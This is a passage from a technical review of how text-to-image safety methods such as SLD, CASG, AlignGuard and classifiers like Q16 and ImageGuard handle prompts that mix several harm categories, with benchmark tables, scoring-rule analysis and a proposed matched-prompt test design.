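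SafetyDPO (since renamed AlignGuard), the fine-tuned model that Xiang and colleagues compared with CASG, combines its parts more carefully. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains one "safety expert" for each of the seven I2P categories. Each expert is a LoRA, a small set of changes to the model's weights. The training data pair a picture made from a harmful prompt with a similar but harmless picture, and the expert learns to make the harmless one more likely.

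Liu and colleagues then merge the seven experts into one. They run 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories, through each expert and record which expert has the strongest activation at each neuron position on each prompt. The merged model takes each neuron from the expert that had the strongest activation there on the most prompts. If that is the violence expert on 40 prompts, the sexual expert on 35 and the others on 25 combined, the merged model gets the violence expert's neuron and loses the sexual expert's.

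This is also a winner-takes-all rule, but CASG assigns a whole generation step to one category, while the merged model combines neurons from several experts and uses them together on every prompt. A prompt for injury and sexual content would receive both corrections, with no risk of a wrong routing decision and no extra time per image. The method assumes that different harms mostly depend on different neurons. Where corrections from two experts depend on the same neuron, the merged model keeps only one expert's version for every prompt.

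| Safety expert | Harmful rate, all categories (%) | Harmful rate, sexual prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 54 |
| Hate | 14 | 11 |
| Violence | 17 | 18 |
| Sexual content | 20 | 16 |
| One expert trained on all seven categories | about 20 | 16 |
| Seven experts merged | 7 | 7 |

(For the expert trained on all categories, Liu and colleagues print an average of 16%, but their seven figures average about 20%.)

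Covering more categories improves protection here, whereas SLD's protection got worse when its list grew from one category to seven. The merged version does better in every category than the expert trained for that category. The experts also help outside their own categories, and the hate expert does better on sexual prompts than even the sexual expert does.

Liu and colleagues suggest that different categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm. Another reason may be the training data. A language model rewrote each harmful prompt as "a very positive statement" to produce its harmless partner, according to the supplement to *AlignGuard* (2025). All seven experts may therefore have learned to push toward similar, pleasant pictures. If so, their corrections would reinforce one another even when the harms have little in common.

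Liu and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that loading several LoRAs into a model can cause interference among the experts, and their own comparison of merging methods gives indirect evidence of it. Averaging the experts' weights left 14% of images harmful, twice as many as their own method. Task vectors, a method that adds the experts' changes together, left 25% harmful and badly degraded the images, with a CLIP score of 4.8 compared with 33.5 for the original model. TIES, which is designed to resolve conflicts between merged models, left 9% harmful, close to their own method's result, but its images matched their captions less well.

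Averaging weakens the experts, but adding all seven at full strength can be worse. Having CASG subtract its top two directions in full could carry a similar risk, although two corrections would change a picture much less than seven.

Weight editing can also appear to handle many harms when it has actually left the model unable to follow prompts. In a test described in the supplement, Liu and colleagues used UCE, an older editing method, to erase 723 harmful concepts. Only 2% of the images from their own test prompts were harmful, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions, which measures how well images match the text, was 3.1. AlignGuard covered the same 723 concepts with a CLIP score of 32.3.

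A language model wrote each of Liu and colleagues' test prompts as a short caption around a single concept. Most of the prompts therefore probably contain one main harm, and they don't establish how the merged model would handle a prompt that mixes several. If injury and sexual content depend on separate neurons, the merged model should correct both. If they depend on the same neurons, the harm that lost more of them in the merge is more likely to remain in the picture.

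## Do filters that sort prompts and images into categories fail on mixtures?

A filter that blocks prompts can miss one of the harms in a mixture and still block the prompt if it detects another. Mixtures cause more trouble when each harm scores just below the filter's threshold, or when the assigned category determines which correction a safeguard applies.

### From scores to a decision

Many classifiers give a prompt or image a score between 0 and 1 for each harm category, and the filter needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision. One rule keeps the highest-scoring category as the only label. Another compares each score with a threshold for that category and acts on every category whose score exceeds it. A filter can also ignore the categories and simply classify the whole prompt as safe or unsafe.

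Suppose a prompt hints at both injury and sex, and a classifier scores it 0.45 for violence and 0.45 for sexual content. With a threshold of 0.5 for each category, the filter lets the prompt through. A rule that keeps only the top category has to break a tie, and it loses one of the harms whichever way the tie goes. But if the scores are probabilities and the two harms are independent, the chance that the prompt contains at least one of them is

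$$1 - (1 - 0.45)(1 - 0.45) \approx 0.70,$$

so an overall threshold of 0.5 would block it.

The independence assumption is doubtful, and the chance of finding at least one harm depends heavily on it. That chance would stay at 0.45 if the two harms always occurred together in prompts like this one, and would be 0.90 if they never did. Harms tend to occur together. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a prompt collection by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the labels for bloody and terrifying content often appear on the same prompt. The two scores also come from one classifier processing the same words, so a single error, such as treating a figure of speech as literal, could raise both. A classifier score of 0.45 also doesn't necessarily mean that 45% of prompts with that score are harmful.

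The combined rule also becomes stricter with every category a developer adds. Seven scores of 0.1 combine to 0.52, which would block a prompt that probably belongs in none of the categories. A developer could raise the overall threshold to compensate, or train a classifier directly on safe and unsafe examples. Q16 is trained directly on such examples and needs no assumption about how the categories relate.

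### Filters that block

When both harms are obvious, a mixed-harm prompt should be easier to block than a prompt with one harm, because the filter has two chances to catch it. This matters in practice because many filters detect only some kinds of harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attached several filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated two pictures per prompt, counting a prompt as a failure if at least one picture got through and showed the harm:

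| Filter | Explicit pornography (%) | Bloody content (%) | Average of 14 categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 67.6 | 79.0 |
| Keyword list | 2.1 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| NSFW-T (text classifier) | 1.3 | 26.1 | 24.7 |
| NSFW-I (image classifier) | 17.2 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| Q16 (image classifier) | 83.4 | 18.0 | 51.0 |
| All four | 0.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

(The published average for NSFW-T is 17.0%, but that repeats the figure for the last category. The 14 figures average 24.7%.)

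NSFW-I stops most pornography but almost no blood, while Q16 stops most blood but almost no pornography. Of the prompts that would otherwise have succeeded, NSFW-I let through about 18% of the pornographic ones, and Q16 let through about 27% of the bloody ones. If the two filters failed independently, about 5% of pictures containing both harms would get past both filters. That is a guess, since a second harm could make the first harder to recognise, but it shows why a mixture isn't automatically a problem for a filter that blocks.

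The table can't confirm the guess because it groups prompts by category rather than by number of labels, although about a sixth of the collection has more than one label. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 have the same limitation, with one row for each policy.

The keyword list probably did better in this test than it would on other prompts, because for most categories it consists of the 20 most frequent risky words in the test prompts themselves. It was also vulnerable to an attack that replaces risky words with invented ones.

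### When the label selects the correction

A wrong label is much more serious for safety guidance, because SLD's violence keywords do little against sexual content. A classifier that chooses the keywords therefore has to identify the kind of harm correctly as well as detect it.

Xiang and colleagues tested this arrangement as an alternative to CASG, which chooses a category again at every step. A language model assigned each prompt to one category before generation, and SLD then used only that category's keywords. One version used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and the other used QwenGuard, which detects unsafe text.

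| Safeguard | I2P (%) | T2VSafetyBench (%) | Unsafe Diffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD with all seven categories | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 |
| SLD with GPT-4o's label | 11.6 | 12.3 | 20.1 |
| SLD with QwenGuard's label | 14.0 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

GPT-4o's labels halved the harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench but raised it by 4.4 percentage points on Unsafe Diffusion, an increase that chance would not easily explain with 904 prompts. On I2P, the difference between GPT-4o's labels and the full list is small enough to be noise. QwenGuard's labels did worse than GPT-4o's on all three collections and better than the full list only on T2VSafetyBench.

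Xiang and colleagues argue that these results occur because language models misclassify mixed or ambiguous prompts, and because a label chosen at the start can't change as the picture develops. They didn't measure either effect. The paper doesn't report how often the labels were right or give separate results for mixed prompts, and it doesn't test a version of CASG that keeps its first choice.

Other experiments suggest that keeping the same label throughout generation isn't the main problem. In the tests on sexual prompts, SLD used its sexual keywords for the whole generation and prevented nearly all the harmful images, so a fixed label can work very well if it is correct. The SAFREE version of CASG also chooses a category only once, and it still improved on plain SAFREE.

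Wrong labels are a more likely explanation, but a prompt needn't mix harms to be labeled wrongly. Unsafe Diffusion includes political content, which doesn't clearly fit any of SLD's seven categories. A language model might also label a prompt as safe, and Xiang and colleagues don't say which keywords SLD used in that case.

The single-harm experiments give a rough idea of how accurate the labels must be. On sexual prompts from T2VSafetyBench, the three wrong keyword lists left an average of 65.5% of images harmful, while the full list left 48.8%. A classifier that picked among the wrong lists at random when it made a mistake would leave fewer harmful images than the full list if it mislabeled fewer than about 73% of the sexual prompts. On violent prompts, where the full list works much better, the limit is about 36%.

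Poor labels can therefore improve results where the full list does badly, and fairly good labels can worsen them where it does well. This fits the table, where plain SLD left 25.2% of images harmful on T2VSafetyBench but only 15.7% on Unsafe Diffusion, so labels had more room to help on T2VSafetyBench. The pattern would look much the same if neither collection contained any mixed-harm prompts.

Mixed prompts may still have contributed. An image counted as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it, so a picture that lost its nudity but kept its gore would probably have counted as a failure. Better classification wouldn't have prevented this, because "violence" and "sexual content" are both correct labels for the wounded person in a sexual scene, and with either label SLD would correct for only one of the two harms.

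An alternative, which the experiment didn't test, is to let the language model name every category that applies and give SLD the keywords for all of them. Whether this works might depend on how the keywords are worded. On sexual prompts, adding the hate keywords to the sexual ones did little damage with SLD's usual list but a lot with the 42-keyword list.

### Image checkers that name a category

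Checkers that look at the finished picture can also reduce a mixture to one label. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues trained a vision-language model called ImageGuard to judge whether a picture is safe and, if not, what is wrong with it. The instruction given to ImageGuard, printed in *Supplementary materials for T2ISafety*, requires the first line of its answer to be "safe" or "unsafe". For an unsafe picture, the second line must include the "violated categories" from a list of nine.

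The plural allows several labels, but the example answer has only one, "sexual", and the training data also encourage single labels. Annotators sorted about 44,000 images for the toxicity and privacy categories. Two people labeled each image independently, a third joined if they disagreed, and the majority decided. When an image mixed several harms, the annotators had to choose the predominant one. A picture with both nudity and gore therefore trained ImageGuard to name only one of them.

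This matters little if a service uses ImageGuard only to withhold pictures, because the first line is enough for that. It matters more to anyone who wants to know which harms remain after a safeguard has acted. If 100 pictures contained both nudity and gore, and the nudity was more prominent in all of them, ImageGuard could report 100 sexual pictures and no violent ones. A safeguard that removed all the nudity but left the gore would then appear to have created 100 violent pictures.

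The single label also affects how well checkers seem to perform. To get credit in Li and colleagues' test, a checker had to name the right category. On a mixed picture that the annotators had labeled "sexual", the answer "violence" would count as an error, even though a filter acting on that answer would have blocked the picture. Li and colleagues scored the checkers with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of harmful items found, and has a maximum of 1. On the toxicity images, which cover harms such as violence, sexual content and hate, ImageGuard scored 0.779, GPT-4o 0.470 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.429. The last two are general-purpose models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

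In the supplement, ImageGuard's F1 ranges from 0.930 for sexual content to 0.737 for violence, 0.619 for hate and 0.469 for humiliation. The definitions of hate and humiliation overlap, since the instruction lists slurs under one and insults based on human traits under the other. Some errors may therefore come from choosing the wrong one of two reasonable labels, although humiliation may also be hard to recognize in an image.

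### When no part of the prompt is harmful

All the rules for combining scores depend on the classifier detecting at least one harm, and in cases of compositional unsafety it may detect none. If it gives a syringe and white powder a score of 0.02 each for illegal activity, even the combined rule gives only 0.04. A threshold low enough to catch that would block many ordinary prompts. A filter can miss a mixed-harm prompt because of the combining rule, but here it fails because the individual scores are too low.

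Zhang, Liang and colleagues built a set of tests called TwoHamsters to measure this. It has about 20,000 prompts based on 51 pairs of concepts, including 5,851 that combine a pair in a way meant to be harmful. Most of the others ask for one concept alone. The researchers tested 13 models and trained an image classifier to judge whether each picture showed both concepts and whether it was unsafe.

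Some of the pairs are debatable. In one, a child in an arcade counts as underage gambling, and in another, milk and a banana count as sexual innuendo. The prompts are supposed to bring out the harmful meaning, but a filter isn't necessarily wrong to pass a picture of a child at an arcade machine.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the unsafe combination on 58.5% of the harmful prompts, while the newer FLUX.1 avoided it on only 1.6%. The older model mostly avoided harm by failing to draw what the prompt described. It drew both concepts for only 48.6% of the prompts, and when it did, it avoided the unsafe meaning just 14.7% of the time.

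FLUX.1's result partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They kept only prompts for which FLUX.1 drew the right concepts, and reviewers then removed those whose pictures didn't show the intended harm. But models not used in this screening show a similar pattern. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew both concepts 93.4% of the time and then avoided the unsafe meaning in only 3.1% of cases. GPT-image-2, which OpenAI offers as a service, avoided it in 4.2% of cases with text prompts, 22.8% when users combined two harmless images, and 26.9% when they edited one.

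Zhang, Liang and colleagues also ran existing filters on unsafe combinations drawn by FLUX.1 and on a smaller number of safe examples. They report how many unsafe combinations each filter caught, and their other figures make it possible to calculate how many safe examples it wrongly flagged:

| Filter | Unsafe combinations caught (%) | Safe examples flagged, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.0 | 0 |
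| NSFW-I | 0.6 | 0 |
| MultiHeaded | 21.5 | about 1 |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7 | about 1 |
| LLaVA-Guard | 46.9 | about 1 |
| Q16 | 52.9 | about 1 |
| NSFW-T | 83.1 | about 35 |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | 92.1 | about 35 |

Filters for explicit content, such as nudity, catch almost nothing. NSFW-T seems to do far better, which is surprising for a filter that checks only the prompt. But it also flags about a third of the safe examples, so much of its success may come from flagging prompts freely. The wording of the prompts may also help it. A language model wrote them with instructions to make the two concepts interact harmfully, so they could be more suggestive than a plain request for a syringe and some white powder.

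Q16 performed more impressively, catching about half of the unsafe combinations while flagging very few safe examples, even though its designers built it to find inappropriate images in general. So a filter that classifies the whole image can detect some of these combinations without a category for them.

Training on such combinations helps further, though classifiers still miss more of the combinations that weren't in their training data. The researchers fine-tuned two image classifiers, MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision, on half of the TwoHamsters examples. When the test used the same pairs of concepts in different prompts, MultiHeaded caught 90.6% of the unsafe cases and PerspectiveVision caught 84.9%. When the test used new pairs, the figures fell to 68.3% and 69.9%.

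Zhang, Liang and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise, but the classifiers still caught around three times as many cases as before the extra training. False alarms are the more serious weakness, at least for MultiHeaded, whose F1 score of 0.577 on unseen pairs implies that about half of the pictures it flagged were safe.

Removing concepts from the model works poorly for a more basic reason. Erasing gore and explicit nudity removes little that most services want to keep, but erasing syringes would spoil pictures of nurses and vaccinations. The researchers tried nine methods for suppressing concepts on SDXL, using ten of the pairs. With the most successful method, KSCU, the model avoided the unsafe combination on 44.6% of harmful prompts, up from 22.8%. Much of that gain came from the model drawing both concepts less often, 61.0% of the time instead of 81.3%. When both did appear,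 it avoided the unsafe meaning in only 13.1% of cases. Its success rate at drawing the concepts in unrelated pairs also fell, from 88.5% to 71.4%.

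## How are safety methods tested on mixed and ambiguous prompts?

A collection of harmful prompts can only test mixtures properly if its labels show which prompts are mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues allowed several labels per prompt in T2I-RiskyPrompt, which makes it useful for such tests. About a sixth of its 6,432 prompts have two or more labels.

### How often harms overlap

To build the collection, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied the usage policies of seven image services and technology companies. They chose six main categories (pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity) and divided these into 14 subcategories. They gathered 12,251 prompts, partly from older collections such as I2P and partly from GPT-4o, and used language models to rewrite them more clearly. After removing near-duplicates, they used GPT-4o to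 propose labels and checked these by hand. They then generated four pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and reviewers removed prompts whose pictures didn't show the intended harm.

The rewriting step may have removed some mixtures, because the language model had instructions to emphasize a single named category. The figure of one sixth comes from a heavily edited collection, so real users might mix harms more or less often.

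The labels are also for subcategories, which makes overlap look more common than it would with broader categories. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues single out four pairs that often occur together:

- bloody content and terrifying content
- bloody content and weapons or conflict
- explicit and borderline pornography
- political figures and political metaphor

Only the first pair combines two main categories. A bloody sword fight counts only as violence under a list like I2P's. None of the four pairs combines violence with sexual content.

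The supplement reports 558 prompts labeled both bloody and terrifying, although its wording could also mean 558 bloody prompts with any second label. Either way, about half of the multi-label prompts involve blood.

Many of the multi-label prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt may contain one harmful thing that fits two definitions. The most common reason for the "terrifying" label is a corpse or an incomplete human body, and the "bloody" label covers any visible blood. A dismembered body can fit both labels, and a safeguard that removes the body removes both harms. A safeguard could therefore do well on most of these prompts and still fail on a prompt for a wounded person in a sexual scene.

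### Harm in the words and harm in the picture

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the overlap between labels to related ideas. For example, a political metaphor often mocks a political figure, so the picture gets both labels.

The labels for explicit and borderline pornography overlap for a different reason. Stable Diffusion 3 sometimes produces a milder picture from an explicit prompt, and the reviewers gave a prompt both labels when its pictures contained elements of both. The labels therefore depend partly on the models used, since the same prompt could produce explicit pictures on one model and merely suggestive ones on another. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit pictures for 97.6% of the explicit prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 for 83.4%, and PixArt for only 20.8%.

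In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues measured how often words and pictures disagree. They had a language model rewrite harmless captions around harmful concepts, generated a picture from each new caption, and labeled the text and the picture separately:

| | Safe picture (%) | Unsafe picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Unsafe caption | 30.5 | 52.3 |

In 39% of the caption-picture pairs, only one of the two was safe. Of the unsafe captions, 37% led to a safe picture. For instance, a caption about fraud may produce an ordinary office scene.

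This matters even more when a prompt combines two harms. If a model draws each harm 63% of the time, independently of the other, it draws both in only 40% of pictures. Researchers who assume both harms were present would credit the safeguard with removing things the model never drew. They can avoid this by first generating every picture without the safeguard.

I2P has a similar problem with its category labels, which come from the searches that found each prompt. A prompt that turned up in searches for two categories can have both labels even if its wording mentions neither. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, relabeled eight prompt collections and found that in most of them, more than 45% of the prompts don't explicitly ask for anything harmful. I2P must be one of these, because it wasn't among the only three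 collections that were clearly different. The I2P prompts with several labels would therefore be a rough test at best.

### One prompt, several possible labels

The eight collections used different labels for the same kind of content, such as "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "sexual content". To compare the collections, Bavalatti and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort all 119,561 prompts into 16 harm categories from a published list of AI risks, plus "benign" and "harmful, other". Each prompt got a single category.

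The new labels often differed from the old ones. Most prompts that their creators had labeled as discrimination or bias ended up under sexual content, and many labeled as criminal activity ended up under economic harm. This was partly due to differences between the lists and partly due to GPT-4o mini.

Bavalatti and colleagues checked 1,316 of the new labels by hand. GPT-4o mini's labels were correct for about 96% of the prompts it had labeled as sexual content, 77% of those it had labeled as violence or extremism, and only 39% of those it had labeled as "fundamental rights". Many of the prompts in this last group belonged in several categories, so no single label could have been fully correct. The researchers recommend allowing more than one label per prompt.

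Sexual content makes up about 49% of the combined prompts, and no other kind of harm makes up more than 8%. A safeguard that works well on sexual content but on little else could therefore get a good average score on prompts drawn at random from these collections.

Some researchers still assign each prompt to one category to simplify the next step. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to inspect a finished picture and redraw it more safely, over several rounds if necessary. For the training data, they sorted unsafe prompts into six categories, relabelling "humiliation" as harassment and "disturbing" as shocking. GPT-4o then judged each picture and suggested changes using the safety rules for that category. This keeps the instructions short and specific, but if a prompt for a sexual scene with a wounded person is filed under "sexual", GPT-4o receives no rules about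 violence. It might still mention the wound, since it can see the whole picture. If it doesn't, the training example may teach the model to add clothes and leave the wound.

Poppi and colleagues instead had a language model assign each of 578 harmful concepts to one or more of 28 categories. "Rape", for example, belongs to the sexual, violence and abuse categories. But many of the categories are similar in meaning, such as violence, brutality, cruelty and abuse, so a plain act of violence could have four labels without mixing distinct kinds of harm.

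The number of labels a prompt receives depends as much on the collection's list of categories as on the prompt. A request for sexual violence has one main label in a collection that files it under "sexual", but three in Poppi and colleagues' dataset. Comparing the share of multi-label prompts in two collections is not very useful unless they use the same categories.

### What the detectors miss

Even with good labels, a test can miss harm that remains if its detector wasn't built to detect it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran several detectors on pictures that people had already judged harmful. These included Q16 and NSFW-I, the two image classifiers they also tested as filters, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. They instructed Qwen either with a general definition of the harm category or with a description of the harmful details that reviewers had noted for each prompt.

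| Type of harmful picture | Q16 (%) | NSFW-I (%) | Qwen, definition (%) | Qwen, details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| Borderline pornography | 3.4 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 93.8 |
| Weapons and conflict | 79.2 | 2.6 | 77.2 | 96.2 |
| Bloody content | 88.5 | 2.2 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Terrifying content | 94.8 | 1.9 | 97.7 | 92.2 |
| Illegal trade | 21.4 | 22.7 | 2.4 | 86.0 |
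| Average of 14 subcategories | 47.9 | 17.1 | 71.0 | 91.8 |

Q16 and NSFW-I had opposite blind spots as filters, and these also affect scoring. Q16 would probably pass a picture if a safeguard removed the blood but left the nudity, while NSFW-I would almost certainly pass one that had lost the nudity but kept the blood. Using a nudity detector together with Q16, as Xiang and colleagues did, covers both cases much better, although Q16 and NSFW-I both do poorly on illegal trade.

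The detailed instructions made the biggest difference where the harm depends on context. For example, a picture of two people exchanging a package looks ordinary unless the detector is told what to look for. However, the table contains only harmful pictures, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The detailed instructions may well cause more false alarms, which this test can't measure.

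Under the instruction, Qwen also checks whether the picture matches *any* of the listed details. If a prompt has two harms and the list covers both, Qwen should answer "yes" when either one still appears in the picture. This rule is right for deciding whether the picture is safe, but the answer doesn't show which harm the safeguard missed.

Separate results for each category can change the verdict on a safeguard completely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested safeguards that had to cover pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities at once. As in their filter tests, a prompt failed if either of its two pictures was harmful:

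| Safeguard | Explicit pornography (%) | Violence (%) | Terrifying content (%) | Illegal activities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| SLD | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 |
| SAFREE | 87.9 | 23.2 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 |

SLD appears to work well against violence but hardly at all against pornography. This fits the finding that SLD's full keyword list protects much less against sexual content than against violence. The two results come from different research groups, which used different prompts and keywords. TRCE, a fine-tuned model, has the best result for pornography and the worst for illegal activities. MACE, which edits the model's weights, does best on everything except pornography, but its pictures match ordinary captions much less well than the unprotected model's do (CLIP scores of 25.1 and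 31.0, respectively).

These rates would be lower if each picture counted separately. If SLD failed independently on the two pictures for each explicit prompt, a failure rate of 87.4% per prompt would mean about 65% per picture, because 1 − 0.35 × 0.35 is about 0.88. Rates of harmful output from different papers can therefore differ only because one counts prompts and another counts pictures.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

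Suppose that 100 pictures all contain both nudity and violence. A safeguard removes the nudity from every picture and leaves all the violence. With perfect detectors, the results are as follows:

| Scoring rule | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity only | 100 | 0 |
| Average of the nudity and violence rates | 100 | 50 |
| Any harm in the picture | 100 | 100 |

The safeguard looks perfect under the first rule and half effective under the second, but the third shows that no picture has become safe. Including the other five I2P categories, all absent from these pictures, would lower the average from 28.6% to 14.3%.

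Each rule suits a different purpose. A nudity score is enough to test whether a method removes nudity. A service deciding whether to show a picture needs the any-harm rule. A researcher trying to improve a safeguard needs separate rates for each harm, because the any-harm rule still counts a picture as unsafe when the safeguard has removed only one of its two harms.

Averages can't be turned into an any-harm rate without more information. If $r_c$ is the share of pictures with harm $c$, the share with at least one harm, $r_{\text{any}}$, satisfies

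$$\max_c r_c \;\le\; r_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_c r_c\Big).$$

If 30% of pictures contain nudity and 30% contain violence, the share that is harmful can range from 30%, when the same pictures contain both, to 60%, when no picture does.

Park and colleagues' average of 15.9% for CALM on I2P prompts leaves the total share of harmful pictures even less certain. If each of the seven category rates is a share of all the pictures, anywhere from 15.9% to 100% of the pictures could be harmful, although the true figure is probably well below 100% because some categories overlap.

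Measured harm rates also depend on how strict the judge is. Park and colleagues told their judge to count implied signs of harm, and with no safeguard its average rate per category was 37.8%. In their tests of SafeEditor, Zhang, Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each picture belonged to any of six harm categories. It classified only 14.7% of the unprotected model's pictures as harmful, even though the share of pictures with any harm can't be lower than the average share per category when the categories are the same. Both groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and took most or all of their prompts from I2P. The choice of prompts may explain part of the gap, since 379 prompts are less than a tenth of I2P, but a rate from one judge can't serve as a baseline for another.

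### A test that would isolate the effect of mixing

Xiang and colleagues kept single-harm prompts fixed and changed the safeguard's list of categories. To measure the effect of mixing harms, a researcher would instead keep the safeguard fixed and change the harms in the prompt.

Each test scene would have four versions: one with nudity, one with violence, one with both and one with neither. A harmless detail of similar length would replace each missing harm, so the mixed prompt isn't longer than the others. All four versions would use the same starting noise, and the researcher would generate each picture with and without the safeguard.

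The test would keep only scenes for which the unprotected model draws the harms requested in each version. Scenes that a model draws reliably may differ from the rest, so the researcher should also report how many scenes were excluded.

The main measurement is how much more often a harm survives when it has company. For harm $A$ mixed with harm $B$,

$$\Delta_A = P(A \text{ survives} \mid A \text{ and } B \text{ requested}) - P(A \text{ survives} \mid \text{only } A \text{ requested}).$$

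Here are some invented results:

| Prompt | Nudity survives (%) | Violence survives (%) | Any harm survives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity only | 10 | – | 10 |
| Violence only | – | 20 | 20 |
| Both, if mixing had no effect | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| Both, as measured | 12 | 45 | 50 |

The third row shows how often at least one harm would survive if the two survived independently, which is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.28. Even a safeguard that mixing doesn't affect would fail more often on mixed prompts, because it has two chances to fail. Comparing 50% with 10% or 20% would therefore exaggerate the effect of mixing. Violence survives 25 percentage points more often when the prompt also asks for nudity, while nudity survives only 2 points more often when the prompt also asks for violence. This difference is a clearer sign of a problem, and it is what one would expect from a safeguard that usually treats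 nudity as the dominant category.

The researcher could check that explanation for CASG, which selects one category at each step, by recording its selections and seeing whether violence remains in the images mainly when CASG never selects violence. For SLD, the researcher could run the mixed prompts twice, once with the full keyword list and once with only the nudity and violence keywords. If violence remains only with the full list, the length of the list is a more likely cause than the mixture of harms.

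Existing datasets could supply much of the material. T2I-RiskyPrompt records which visible details make each prompt's pictures harmful, so a researcher could replace one of those details in a mixed prompt with something harmless. Poppi and colleagues' dataset already pairs each harmless caption with a harmful one about the same scene, and adding a second concept to both would provide the other two versions. Meng and colleagues' prompts for Concept Corrector each have at least two targets, so they would need matching single-target versions.

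### Harmless prompts near the boundary

A safeguard could pass the mixed-harm test by distorting every picture, so the test also needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These could have the same four-part structure, with one prompt for a boxing match, one for a classical nude statue, one for both, and one for neither. If the safeguard changes the picture with both much more than the others, it may be combining weak evidence of two harms into a false alarm.

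Tests of whether a safety method is too strict have to count unnecessary changes to safe pictures as well as refusals. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested SafeEditor on OVERT, a collection that includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. They report that it wrongly rejected 0.13% of safe pictures, compared with 31.42% for the image checker ImageGuard and 0.83% for the prompt filter GuardT2I. But they counted a picture as rejected only if SafeEditor still hadn't accepted it after three rounds of editing, so a safe picture that it needlessly changed and then accepted didn't count as an error.

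GPT-4o also judged which pictures were safe in this test. SafeEditor was trained on GPT-4o's judgments, so the test could favor it over filters trained on labels from other sources. A better check would be to compare each edited picture with the original, or to ask people whether it still shows what the prompt requested.

### How many prompts are enough?

With few prompts, chance can easily hide the effect of mixing or create one that isn't there. If a safeguard's true harmful rate is $p$ and a test uses $n$ separate prompts with one picture each, the measured rate will usually (95% of the time) lie within about

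$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true one.

| True rate (%) | Margin with 30 prompts (percentage points) | Margin with 500 prompts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±17.9 | ±4.4 |
| 20 | ±14.3 | ±3.5 |
| 10 | ±10.7 | ±2.6 |

The formula becomes unreliable for low rates in small samples. At a true rate of 10%, for example, the margin for 30 prompts would extend below zero. A safeguard with no failures in 30 prompts could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%. With no failures in 500 prompts, the upper limit would be about 0.6%.

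Bavalatti and colleagues' estimate of label accuracy is less precise for the category "deception", where they hand-checked 30 labels, than for sexual content, where they checked 491. For deception, they estimate an accuracy of 56%, with a plausible range from 39% to 73%. For sexual content, the range is 94% to 97%.

Park and colleagues compared versions of CALM in trials of 30 prompts each. The full method had a harmful rate of 6.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points between trials. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.6 points at that rate, so most of the variation probably reflects the small samples. These trials can show that the full method is much better than a version with a 45.6% harmful rate, but not whether it is better than one at 10%.

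Comparing two separate groups of prompts makes the uncertainty larger. For rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points with 30 prompts in each group and 6 points with 500. Drawing more pictures from the same prompts helps less than adding new prompts, because pictures from one prompt tend to fail together.

Matched prompts give a more precise comparison from the same number of scenes. Suppose that violence still appears in 50 of 500 scenes when the prompt asks only for violence, and in 75 when it also asks for nudity. With two unrelated groups of prompts, this difference of 5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4.1 points. With matched prompts, scenes that give the same result both times don't add to the uncertainty. If violence appeared only with the mixed prompt in 40 scenes and only with the single-harm prompt in 15, the margin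 would fall to about 2.9 points.
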